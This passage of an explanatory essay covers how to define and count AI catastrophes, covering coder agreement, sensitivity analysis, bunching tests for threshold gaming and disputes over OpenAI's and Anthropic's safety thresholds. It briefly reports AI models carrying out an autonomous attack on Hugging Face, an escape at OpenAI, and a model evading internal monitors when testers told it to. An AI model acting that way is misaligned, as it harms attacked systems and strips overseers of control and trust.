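| First coder: serious | 6 | 5 |
| First coder: not serious | 5 | 184 |

They agree on 190 of the 200 reports, or 95%, mainly because most reports are obviously minor. Of the 16 reports that at least one of them called serious, they agree on only six.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. Each coder calls 5.5% of the reports serious, so if they had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed about 89.6% of the time. Kappa compares the agreement they achieved beyond chance with the most they could have achieved:

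kappa = (0.95 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.52 would be a poor basis for deciding whether serious incidents had risen by 10%. Coders should publish the full table with kappa, because the table shows where they disagreed.

A language model can classify thousands of reports, but getting the same labels twice shows only that it is consistent, since it could make the same mistake both times. A better test is to compare its labels with those of people who have read the original reports, and to check rare, serious events separately.

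The same exercise would be useful for legal triggers. A regulator could give several compliance teams short descriptions of ten near misses and ask which they would report. If the teams disagreed about whether an escape like the one at OpenAI "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", the regulator would need to explain the phrase before relying on the reports.

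## Running a sensitivity analysis

Two coders can agree on every fact about an incident and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe, because they define the term differently. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst repeats the same count or comparison under several reasonable definitions to see which results change and by how much.

Social scientists call a very thorough sensitivity analysis a multiverse analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: listing the decisions that could have gone another way, finding legitimate alternatives for each, discarding combinations that make no sense, and running the analysis with each one that remains. The same steps work for a harm threshold if the database has kept enough detail.

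### From raw records to results

Nobody can recode an entry labelled only "catastrophic" or "not catastrophic". Each entry should give the date of each harm and list deaths, serious injuries and financial losses in separate columns, with low, best and high estimates. It should also record what connects the harms and what the model did, because the event rule and the attribution rule depend on those facts.

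The analyst then lists the values worth trying for each part of the definition. A list for AI catastrophes might look like this, with damage of more than $1 billion also enough to qualify throughout:

| Part | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Deaths only; deaths and serious injuries |
| Number | More than 50 people; more than 100; at least 1,000 |
| Time window | No limit; any 12 months |
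| Event rule | Single incident, read narrowly; common cause; all harm from one developer's models |
| Attribution rule | The model was necessary for the harm; the model was necessary or made the harm worse |
| Exclusions | All of California's; none |

Multiplying the number of values in each row gives 144 definitions. Of these, 24 make no sense, such as those that add up all the harm from one developer's models with no time limit. Removing them leaves 120.

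Applying 120 definitions to the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues found would take about a million decisions. A computer can make them in seconds if the facts are already recorded in columns, but people still have to establish those facts, which is slow.

The analyst should publish which events enter or leave the list as each choice changes, and which conclusions change as a result. An organisation that adopts a new definition without recoding its old entries should at least warn readers about the break. The Early Warning Project gave such a warning in *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19*. It had started to cover killings by non-state groups and had changed its methods, so it told readers not to compare its risk estimates for 2014–16 directly with later ones.

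### Eight invented incidents

As a small example of the results, assume that each of these incidents involved a different developer's model and met the attribution rule.

| Incident | What happened | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| A | A fault kills 12 people in a day | Malfunction |
| B | One chemical release kills 5 people and seriously injures 60 | Biological or chemical |
| C | One chatbot fault leads to 140 separate deaths in ten months | Malfunction |
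| D | One cyberattack causes $1.4 billion of damage | Cyberattack |
| E | 900 cyberattacks in five months cost $2.5 billion in total | Cyberattack |
| F | One accident kills between 45 and 70 people | Malfunction |
| G | One outbreak kills 3,000 people | Biological or chemical |
| H | Thieves steal a model's weights, but no harm follows | Theft |

The next table applies six definitions to these records and counts the incidents of each type.

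| Definition | Incidents that qualify | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | All eight | Malfunction |
| Thousands of deaths | G | Biological or chemical |
| More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | B, D, G, perhaps F | Biological or chemical |
| The same, but counting only deaths | D, G, perhaps F | Tie |
| More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion, from a common cause | B, C, D, G, perhaps E and F | Biological or chemical, possibly tied |
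| At least 100 deaths or $1 billion from one developer's models in 12 months | C, D, E, G | Cyberattack |

Even with no coding mistakes, an analyst could get three different answers about the most common cause of serious AI harm from the same eight records, depending on the threshold rule. A government that used the single-incident rule might fund the screening of orders for dangerous biological and chemical materials, while one that used the 12-month rule might fund cybersecurity.

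The table also shows which choices matter for each incident. Whether C and E count depends mainly on the event rule, because each consists of many small harms. F depends on an unsettled death toll, so the analyst should run it at both 45 and 70 and mark it as uncertain. A and H don't qualify under any of the definitions with a minimum, so they need a reporting trigger instead. The theft of the weights would set off the one in the FRONTIER Act.

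Whether B qualifies depends on both the threshold and the rule on injuries. At a threshold of 50, it qualifies only if serious injuries count. At a threshold of 100, it fails either way, since only 65 people were killed or seriously injured. An analyst who started from 100 and changed one choice at a time would find that the rule on injuries made no difference, which is a good reason to test the choices in combination.

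Analysts sometimes fit a simplified model to all the results to rank the choices by importance, but that can hide interactions between them. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) shows that such models often fit poorly, and notes that researchers seldom report how well they fit.

Biological and chemical events cause the most deaths under all six definitions. But this result depends entirely on event G, which accounts for about 93% of the deaths in the list. Without G, malfunctions would cause the most deaths in the full list, with about 200 against five. An analyst should therefore repeat the analysis with the largest event removed, as well as with other definitions.

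A well-known 2014 study had a similar weakness. It found that hurricanes with feminine names killed more people than those with masculine names. *IPMAN* (Linde, Sun and Chan, 2026) recounts how other researchers later tried 1,728 combinations of analysis choices and found that the result depended on decisions such as whether to remove outliers.

Summarising a sensitivity analysis with a percentage, such as "cyberattacks came first under 40% of definitions", can mislead because the percentage depends on which definitions the analyst listed. In *IPMAN*, Linde and colleagues argue against interpreting results separately from the choices that produced them. If someone added thresholds of 2,000, 2,500 and 2,900 deaths to the example, only G would meet them. The share of definitions that put biological and chemical events first would rise, although nobody would have learned anything new about the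 events.

*What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, discusses an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most frequent result is the most likely to be right. Stating the condition a result depends on, such as "C qualifies only if separate deaths with the same cause count together", is more useful than giving the percentage of analyses in which C qualifies, because readers can decide whether those deaths should count together.

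### Fixing the list in advance

The developer responsible for C would prefer the single-incident rule, and a campaigner for stricter regulation would prefer the 12-month rule. If either could choose the definitions after seeing the results, the analysis would be little better than picking one convenient definition.

The usual remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before running the analysis. Linde and colleagues recommend it because choosing the "important" alternatives can itself sway the result. Ideally, they say, independent experts would also check the whole list first and remove options they find implausible. One way to arrange this is a registered report, in which reviewers assess a study's plan before the researchers carry it out.

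For a harm threshold, the plan should include the values for each part of the definition, a sentence defending each value, the combinations to leave out, and the conclusions to test. It should also state what would count as a change in a conclusion. For example, the analyst could commit to calling a leading cause "stable" only if it ranks first under every definition, both with and without the largest event.

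To decide which values belong together, Linde and colleagues use a scheme by the psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad. It distinguishes alternatives that are equally good, alternatives where one is better, and alternatives where nobody knows whether one is better. Only equally good alternatives belong in the same analysis. Analysts should test the others separately and drop any option they already know to be worse.

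By that standard, thresholds of 50 and 60 people can go in the same analysis, since nobody has given a reason for California's 50 that would rule out 60. A threshold of one injury may be right for a reporting trigger, but that is a different question, so it doesn't belong in the same analysis. Nobody knows which of the two readings of "a single incident" is correct, so an analyst should show the results for each separately.

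Rohrer and colleagues doubt that such a scheme will settle many arguments. They point out that, without preregistration, researchers could decide which options are equivalent based on whether they support their result. Even honest researchers may list different options as equivalent. For example, two teams analysed the same three datasets on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One concluded that any link was small, but the other disputed some of the first team's choices, looked at social media specifically, and found a substantial negative link for girls.

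Preregistration is also weaker when the events have already happened. Analysts who work on AI incidents already know about the Minab strike and the Binance theft, so they could list threshold values in advance and still know which ones would exclude those events. It helps to take values from published laws and company policies, because the analyst did not invent them, and to invite a developer and one of its critics to nominate values. Anyone should still be able to suggest a new value later, as long as the analyst marks it as a late addition.

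Testing a longer list of alternatives doesn't always make a sensitivity analysis fairer. In *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) produced more than 3.6 billion estimates on four topics. For the generosity of welfare states, they combined 262,143 sets of control variables (other conditions the model accounts for) with 1,512 combinations of other choices. Most of the factors they tested had many significant estimates that were positive and many that were negative. The choice of control variables mattered less than the choice of outcome measure and cases.

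The sociologist Katrin Auspurg replied that including unjustified models can vastly overstate uncertainty, according to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025). When Auspurg filtered out most of those models, the estimates became more stable. Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered that scholars disagree about which models are justified, so narrowing the list first may remove the disagreement that the analysis should reveal.

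Auspurg's advice suits harm thresholds better, because people seriously propose only a few definitions and an analyst can defend each one. The reply is still a good argument against letting one person write the list of definitions alone. A long list of near-identical options is just as misleading. Linde and colleagues imagine an analyst who averages a billion numbers a million times, leaving out a different typical number each time. The answers would agree almost perfectly, but their agreement would not show that the result is robust.

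### Which causes of war survive

Sambanis kept the statistical model the same and changed the list of wars. *Sensitivity Analysis of Empirical Results on Civil War Onset* (Hegre and Sambanis, 2006) instead kept the definition of civil war and the period the same, and tested 88 variables from earlier studies with different sets of control variables. Hegre and Sambanis explain that earlier studies differed in their definitions, countries, years and models all at once. When two studies disagreed, readers could not tell which difference was responsible.

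The following conditions went with a higher risk of civil war even when the control variables changed:

- a large population and low income
- slow economic growth
- recent political instability and inconsistent democratic institutions
- a small military and rough terrain
- undemocratic neighbours and neighbours prone to war

Measures of ethnic difference were robust only for lower-level armed conflict. The two estimates in Sambanis's earlier comparison differed in the same direction, but the gap could easily have been due to chance. The newer result is better evidence because it does not depend on one choice of control variables, although the smaller number of full-scale wars may still explain part of it.

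Economic growth was robust in this study, but it had not been significant with any of Sambanis's twelve lists of wars. A finding can therefore survive many changes to the model and still depend on the definition, or survive changes to the definition and still depend on the model. Testing only one of these leaves the analysis incomplete, and the 2019 replications with a new list of wars showed how much the definition can matter.

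*Explaining Post-Cold-War Civil Conflict among 17 Billion Models* (Jetter, Mahmood and colleagues, 2020) describes the method behind the 2006 study as extreme bounds analysis, which the economist Edward Leamer developed in the 1980s. A researcher repeatedly estimates the effect of one factor, using a different set of control variables each time, and looks at the lowest and highest results. In the strictest version, a factor is robust only if both extremes are significant and have the same sign.

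Research on income and civil conflict shows why a sensitivity analysis is worth doing. Jetter and colleagues found that a roughly 2.7-fold increase in a country's income per person was associated with a 15-percentage-point fall in the chance of a civil conflict between 1992 and 2017. When they controlled for political rights and infant mortality, the fall shrank to about six points and was no longer statistically significant. They chose those two controls to show that the result could change, so the example proves only that such changes are possible.

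Their main analysis covers 175 countries and 34 factors. Each factor can be in or out of a model, which gives 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, possible models. They searched for the models that best fit the data instead of running them all, and estimated the probability that each factor belongs in the model. The table shows some results for whether a country was in conflict, using five-year periods.

| Factor | Probability at 25 deaths a year | Probability at 1,000 deaths a year |
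|---|---|---|
| Years of peace beforehand | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.975 | Below 0.5 |
| Income per person | 0.520 | Below 0.5 |

A long peace was associated with a lower risk at both thresholds, but population and income mattered only at the lower one. Like Sambanis, Jetter and colleagues suspect that population matters partly because the threshold is an absolute number. If so, it should also matter at 1,000 deaths. There may have been too few cases to show the effect there, since 71 of the countries had a conflict in the period but only 35 had a war.

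The weak result for income also seems to contradict Hegre and Sambanis. The two studies cover different periods, and Jetter and colleagues included life expectancy and infant mortality, which are closely tied to income. But Jetter and colleagues report similar results without those two factors, so their overlap with income probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

Another of their "robust" findings may depend on one case. In the comparison of whole countries, a larger Jewish share of the population was associated with more conflict at both thresholds. Israel is the only country with a Jewish majority, and it was in conflict for much of the period, so the result may have much more to do with that country than with religion. A second run without Israel would help check this, as with the outbreak in the invented example.

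Another weakness of extreme bounds analysis is that it gives a badly fitting model as much influence as a good one. The test is hard to pass, and a single absurd model can make a factor fail, so a failure is much weaker evidence than a pass.

*What Drives State-Sponsored Violence?* (Freire and Uzonyi, 2018) applied the method to mass killing by governments, testing 40 variables on 177 countries from 1945 to 2013. Few of the variables were robust. In the paper's 2022 version, the risk was lower in richer countries, under stable regimes and after the Cold War, and higher with ethnic diversity, civil war and earlier political turmoil.

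They also used machine learning to find which variables best predicted killings in data not used for training. National income did well in both tests. Variables such as urban population and the number of military personnel also did well in the prediction test, but that version's summary does not list them among the robust factors. Forecasting AI incidents may therefore require different variables from explaining what causes them.

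### A dataset with an adjustable threshold

Most of these studies had to accept the original coders' threshold, but Butcher and colleagues designed the Targeted Mass Killing dataset so that users could set their own. For each of its 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017, they recorded yearly deaths where possible, with low, best and high estimates when sources disagreed. They also recorded the killers, the targeted groups, and evidence that the killers meant to destroy a group, either from public statements or from organised preparations such as separating people by identity.

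They suggest one way to combine deaths and intent into a scale:

| Score | Evidence of intent | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither kind | 25–999 |
| 2 | Neither kind | 1,000 or more |
| 3 | Statements or preparations | 25–999 |
| 4 | Statements or preparations | 1,000 or more |
| 5 | Both | 25–999 |
| 6 | Both | 1,000–9,999 |
| 7 | Both | 10,000–99,999 |
| 8 | Both | 100,000 or more |

Butcher and colleagues set the threshold for genocide or politicide at a score of 4, which gives 85 cases. Their written description also requires at least 1,000 deaths, but an episode with a score of 5 has fewer. An episode with 300 deaths and clear evidence of both kinds would therefore meet the threshold on the scale but not the written description. A user can apply either version to the raw figures, but should state which.

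Using their threshold, Butcher and colleagues identify 72 cases between 1955 and 2017, while the older data from the Political Instability Task Force have 44. Changing the number of deaths in the threshold would not make the two lists match. For example, the task force coded the whole of Sudan's first civil war, from 1956 to 1972, as a genocide, but Butcher and colleagues found evidence of targeted killing only in two massacres in 1965. They explain each decision in a "data diary", which also records how confident the coder was.

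They also tested the same conditions under several definitions of mass killing. The table gives three of the results, with standard errors in brackets.

| Condition | State-led mass killing | All targeted mass killing | Genocide or politicide, new data | Genocide or politicide, task force data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil conflict | 0.44 (0.10) | 0.39 (0.08) | 0.32 (0.11) | 0.41 (0.13) |
| Successful coups | 1.65 (0.27) | 1.36 (0.30) | 1.47 (0.34) | 1.58 (0.40) |
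| War between states | 0.71 (0.46) | 1.11 (0.32) | 1.41 (0.41) | 0.11 (0.80) |

Civil conflict and coups were associated with a higher risk under all four definitions, so a government could treat them as warning signs without first settling on a definition of genocide. War between states was significant only with the new data. The task force estimate is too imprecise to confirm or contradict the others.

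Users can raise the dataset's threshold above 25 deaths a year, but they can't lower it, because the coders left out episodes below that level. They also can't remove the requirement that the killers targeted a group. Butcher and colleagues checked every case in an Uppsala dataset on attacks against civilians and kept only 28% of them.

An AI incident database meant to support many definitions should therefore set its entry requirements as low as is practical. If the coders in the invented example had recorded only incidents with at least ten deaths, they would have left out B, and nobody could discover later that counting injuries would have made it a catastrophe.

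### When no event has crossed the threshold

If no event has crossed any of the thresholds, every definition gives a count of zero. The result would look stable, but only because there was nothing to classify. An analyst with no cases also can't find out which conditions make a catastrophe more likely, or whether a threshold of 50 picks out a different kind of event from a threshold of 100.

Events that miss one part of a definition can still be useful in a sensitivity analysis. The Minab strike and the Binance theft were so large that raising California's threshold from 50 to 100 would not affect either one. Removing its list of conduct could bring both within the definition, if they met its other requirements. For the largest events so far, the threshold therefore matters less than the conduct requirement.

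Where there are no such events, an analyst can vary scenarios instead. Suppose a model helps someone make a toxin, and the poisoning kills 30 people if hospitals diagnose it within a day and 120 if they take a week. With a threshold of 50 or 100 deaths, the scenario counts as a catastrophe only if diagnosis takes a week, and with a threshold of 1,000 it doesn't count in either case. This can't show how likely the poisoning is, but it does show a developer that the speed of diagnosis deserves more research than the choice between 50 and 100.

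Estimates of likelihood have to come from models or experts. The Monkey Cage's *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (2015) describes how the Early Warning Project collected such estimates in its Expert Opinion Pool. The project asked people for the probability of a defined event within a set time, such as a new mass killing in Yemen before 2016, and combined their answers.

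The same experts could answer an AI question at several thresholds. The figures below are invented:

| Event within five years | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | 30% | 3% |
| Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 0.5% | 1% |

Cyberattacks are ten times as likely as biological attacks at the lower threshold but half as likely at the higher one. A developer could therefore rank either risk first, depending on which threshold it used. The questions also provide a check on the experts. Anyone who gives a higher probability for thousands of deaths than for more than 50 has made a mistake, because any event that kills thousands also kills more than 50.

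Analysts should also test how they combine experts' answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of a biological attack at 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 1% and 20%. The average is about 4.4%, but the median is 1%, and without the highest estimate the average falls to about 0.6%. Publishing all five answers would show that most of the average comes from one expert, who might be badly wrong or might know something the others don't.

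Researchers can check forecasts of mass killing because enough mass killings happen. Nobody can yet check forecasts of AI events that kill thousands of people. An analyst could ask the same experts to forecast smaller incidents, score those forecasts after a year, and give less weight to experts who did badly. A good record on small incidents would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that an expert can judge a kind of disaster that has never happened.

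## Checking for gaming near a threshold

Whoever has to report a disaster may gain a lot from whether it kills 50 people or 51, while experts who forecast one gain little. HHS, the U.S. health department, says it investigated every breach of medical records reported for 2024 that affected 500 or more people. The smaller breaches affected 340,618 people in total, but HHS investigated only two of them. A hospital that lost 510 patients' records could therefore almost certainly avoid an investigation by finding a reason to leave 11 patients out of its count.

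The temptation to game a threshold is greatest when the count is just above it. If a rule covers "more than 50" deaths, a developer facing a count of 53 would need to dispute only three deaths to stay outside it, whereas nobody could argue a count of 5,000 down to 50. Analysts who suspect gaming therefore look at a narrow band on either side of the threshold.

### How a bunching test works

Bunching is an unusual pile-up of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. To test for it, an analyst groups events by size, fits a smooth curve to the counts in groups well away from the threshold, and uses the curve to predict how many events should fall just below and just above the threshold. The table shows 254 invented incidents under a rule that applies to incidents with more than 50 victims.

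| Victims | Incidents recorded | Incidents the curve predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 66 | 66 |
| 31–40 | 54 | 54 |
| 41–50 | 58 | 44 |
| 51–60 | 22 | 36 |
| 61–70 | 30 | 30 |
| 71–80 | 24 | 24 |

Away from the threshold, each group has on average about 18% fewer incidents than the one before. If that pattern held at the threshold, there would be 44 incidents just below it and 36 just above. The recorded counts are 58 and 22, which is what we would see if 14 incidents had been moved from just above the threshold to just below it.

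Chance could account for part of the gap, but it would produce an excess as large as 14 only about once in a thousand tries. If each of the 80 incidents near the line had a 55% chance of falling below it, the standard error of the number below would be √(80 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 4.4, and 14 is just over three times that. This calculation treats the curve as exact, so a real test would need somewhat more data.

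The number of cases needed depends mostly on how common the gaming is. The next table shows how many incidents with 41 to 60 victims an analyst would need for an 80% chance of detecting the gaming, again using the 55% figure and allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Share of incidents just above the line that developers move below it | Incidents needed near the line |
|---|---|
| One half | About 27 |
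| One third | About 65 |
| One fifth | About 185 |
| One tenth | About 750 |

If developers reported every incident near the threshold as below it, six incidents would be enough to detect the gaming, because six honestly reported incidents would all fall below the threshold only about 3% of the time.

So far, too few AI incidents have had around 50 victims for anyone to run a bunching test on an AI casualty threshold. The Minab strike and the Binance theft are too large to help. A lack of visible bunching would not show that developers are honest.

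The test could work sooner on the computing thresholds, because developers train many models. A cluster of models just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would suggest that the rule affects what developers build. It would not show that they cheated, since a developer that really stops at 9 × 10²⁴ operations has broken no rule.

Rounding can also produce a pile-up at 50. People who don't know an exact toll often round to 50, which doesn't meet California's threshold. An analyst can check whether similar pile-ups appear at 40 and 60, where there is no threshold, and whether the one at 50 existed before the law took effect.

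The 500-person line for medical records has a related complication. Bluesight, a company that sells software to hospitals, noted in 2024 that some breach reports give the number affected as 500. An organisation may enter that figure as a placeholder until it knows the real one. Such placeholders would create a cluster on the unfavourable side of the line, whereas gaming would create one on the favourable side. Nobody appears to have published a sound bunching study of this threshold. Outsiders would struggle to do one because the department's public list leaves out individual breaches below 500.

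### China's death ceilings

The best evidence that officials manipulate death counts near a threshold comes from workplace and other accidents in China. The American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the economist Raymond Fisman, describes how years of worsening accidents in coal mines, chemical plants and other industries led China in 2004 to start setting yearly "death ceilings" for each province, covering several categories of accident. Officials whose province exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance of promotion.

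Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the deaths that provinces reported with the ceilings they had to meet. In every category, many provinces reported totals just under the ceiling and few reported totals just over it. Provinces can't normally control accidental deaths precisely enough to produce that pattern, so Fisman and Wang treat it as a sign of manipulation.

When there is a sharp drop, some of the missing deaths may have been prevented rather than hidden. An official whose province was near its ceiling in December could shut a dangerous mine for three weeks, which would save lives. The official could also record a December death in January or classify it as something other than an accident. To tell prevented deaths from hidden ones, an investigator could compare the official figures with hospital or insurance records and check whether reported deaths jumped each January.

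Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, which could mean safer workplaces, more concealment or both. Past deaths influenced the next year's ceiling, so officials had a reason to exaggerate the toll to get an easier target, but Fisman and Wang found no evidence that they did.

Like AI developers under current laws, the Chinese officials faced the consequences of the figures they supplied. The main difference is that China had data from many provinces and several kinds of accident every year, whereas an AI regulator may see one borderline catastrophe in a decade. The regulator would therefore have to investigate that case directly.

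### Ways to game an AI threshold

An investigator with a single case can look for the traces that each kind of gaming would leave.

| Method | Evidence that would reveal it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one event into several | Several reports that share one fault, one repair and one internal investigation | The harms had separate causes |
| Choosing the low casualty estimate | Low estimates near the line and middle estimates elsewhere | Early counts often miss victims |
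| Denying that the model materially contributed | Logs of the model's work, or a rerun of the same task without the model | The attacker had other help that was just as good |
| Delaying the count | Dated messages showing when staff knew about the harm | Victims came forward slowly |
| Revising the framework as a model nears its limit | Test results from before the change, and a rating of the model under both versions | The old wording had stopped making sense |

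Splitting one incident into several is hard to challenge in California as long as nobody has settled what "a single incident" means. But an investigator can look at how the developer's own engineers treated the events. If they opened one file and fixed one safeguard, the company will have trouble explaining why it reported six unrelated incidents to the state.

A developer's marketing can help assess how much its model contributed to an attack. A company that advertised its model as able to find and exploit software flaws unaided can't easily argue afterward that the model was no better than a search engine. Logs are better evidence, though, because the company may have exaggerated in its advertising.

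Low estimates near a threshold need to be compared with the developer's estimates for other incidents, because early counts usually rise as investigators find more victims. Suppose a developer estimates the number of victims in 20 incidents and 16 of the estimates turn out to be too low. If honest mistakes were equally likely in either direction, 16 or more would be too low about 0.6% of the time, but the usual rise in early counts could explain the result without any gaming. It would be more suspicious if the developer's first estimates were 30% too low for incidents near the threshold and only 10% too low for the rest.

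Ordinary errors should be about as common far from the threshold as near it, while gaming should be concentrated near the threshold and favour the developer. Honest revision of a framework is harder to distinguish from gaming, because a developer may have good reasons for a change that also suits it. A change is more likely to be honest if the developer announced it before it had the test results, or if the change made its work more expensive.

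### Disputes over OpenAI's thresholds

There is no public evidence that an AI developer has manipulated a count of deaths or dollars to stay below a harm threshold. The documented disputes of 2025 and 2026 concern capability thresholds and the duties attached to them.

One dispute began in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety work.

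OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It argued that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods (long-range autonomy), and that its tests and experts had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

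The Midas Project's reading of the main table in OpenAI's framework is better than OpenAI's. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment in large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" autonomy appears only in the next column, which describes the risk. A second table gives OpenAI's reading some support because it links a report on misalignment safeguards to long-range autonomy.

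The timing also counts against OpenAI. It explained its reading of the rule in the safety report released with the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it adopted that reading before it knew the test results. But in the same report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. A company determined to avoid its own safeguards could have used that doubt to leave the model below High. Careless drafting therefore seems more likely than deliberate gaming. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

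Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that Calvin and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models involved in the July attack on Hugging Face appeared to have reached the Critical threshold. If so, OpenAI's own rules required it to halt their development. The company did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating, but said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

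On 7 August, OpenAI said it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, High. In September, it said Astra, which was not involved, was the first model it had rated Critical. This implies that the second model in the attack, which was unreleased, had not been rated Critical either. OpenAI did not explain in either announcement why the attack fell short of the Critical threshold.

Johnston suggested that this may be because the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have included the most severe kind. However, a model can also qualify by carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, whatever the severity of the flaws it uses. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was not a hardened target or that the methods were not new. Until it makes that argument publicly, outsiders can't tell whether the rating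 is sound or was chosen for convenience.

The attack also weakened the defence OpenAI gave in February. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards for autonomous models were.

### Changing the rules as models improve

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in August to revise its Preparedness Framework, while its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. On timing alone, this looks like the last method in the table. OpenAI said it was making the change because its standards had to become stricter as models became more capable, and because it needed a broader approach covering the whole of training. It had also written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

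OpenAI's next steps are good evidence against gaming. It rated Astra as Critical under the existing definition when it could have changed the definition first. The rating and the related security work also took time and computing power. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

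After a developer admits that a model has crossed a threshold, the pressure may shift from the rating to the judgement of whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough and released the model two days after confirming its Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI points out that Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security restrictions. An auditor should examine the judgement about safeguards at least as closely as the rating.

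An earlier revision is harder to assess. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2025) that she worried about moving the goalposts just as AI systems were "inching up on particular risks". OpenAI answered that persuasion did not fit its criteria. To test Bogen's concern, an auditor would need the persuasion scores of the models OpenAI was developing at the time.

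Anthropic made a more radical change on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, report that one of the company's reasons was that its own thresholds gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed them. Crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is an unusually frank description of the incentive to game a threshold, although it is not an admission that Anthropic acted on it.

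Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable. It also removed the lower of two thresholds for AI research, which a model would have reached if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks. The remaining threshold is the ability to compress two years of progress into one.

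Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. A model that could replace only the most junior researchers would have crossed the old threshold but not this one.

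Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It kept its existing protections and promised regular reports on overall risk. Anthropic (2026) also presented the revision as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders nevertheless believe the company broke its commitments.

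Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Their defence is persuasive about honesty, since Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, but the company still loosened its own obligations while its models were improving. Measuring how much this helped Anthropic would require rating its best model of February 2026 under both the old and the new thresholds.

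Such checks need an archive of past versions, because Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. The current version uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves numerical definitions to separate documents written for laws such as SB 53. Because the policy has no numerical threshold, nobody can understate a count to stay below it, but Anthropic has more discretion over what qualifies.

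### What the remedies cost

Developers could report their raw counts, with low, best and high estimates, before anyone decides whether the event crossed the threshold. A regulator could then see that an event reported as "below 50" had a range of 44 to 90. According to Bluesight, the U.S. health department already asks organisations to estimate an uncertain number of victims and send updates if they learn more. Bluesight also asked whether organisations that had entered 500 should already have updated their reports, so the rule probably needs a deadline for updates. The main drawback for developers is legal exposure, because victims' lawyers will quote the high estimate. Some developers may respond with ranges too wide to be useful.

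Several graded tiers would reduce the reward for moving an event across any one threshold. If crossing a single threshold costs a developer $10 million in audits and delays, disputing whether one victim counts could save it the full $10 million. With four thresholds that cost $2.5 million each, the same dispute could save only $2.5 million. But regulators would have to check four thresholds for gaming, and coders would face more borderline cases. The lower tiers also need real consequences. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its framework in 2025 because they had played no practical part in its work. Anthropic acknowledges in its July policy that earlier thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible for automated research.

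A simpler option is to add a margin below the threshold. A rule could require developers to hand over their figures for any event with 40 to 50 victims, without the other duties that apply above 50. Developers might also game the new threshold at 40, though probably not much if crossing it only means filling in a short form. Regulators could also investigate a random tenth of the events below the margin, so that no developer could count on escaping attention. Either approach would spend investigators' time on events that turn out to be harmless or correctly reported.

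Independent coders offer the best chance of telling gaming from error. Suppose they recheck 40 events near the threshold and disagree with the developer about ten. If the developer's count was too low in five cases and too high in five, the likely cause is error. If honest mistakes are equally likely in either direction, all ten counts would be too low only about once in a thousand times.

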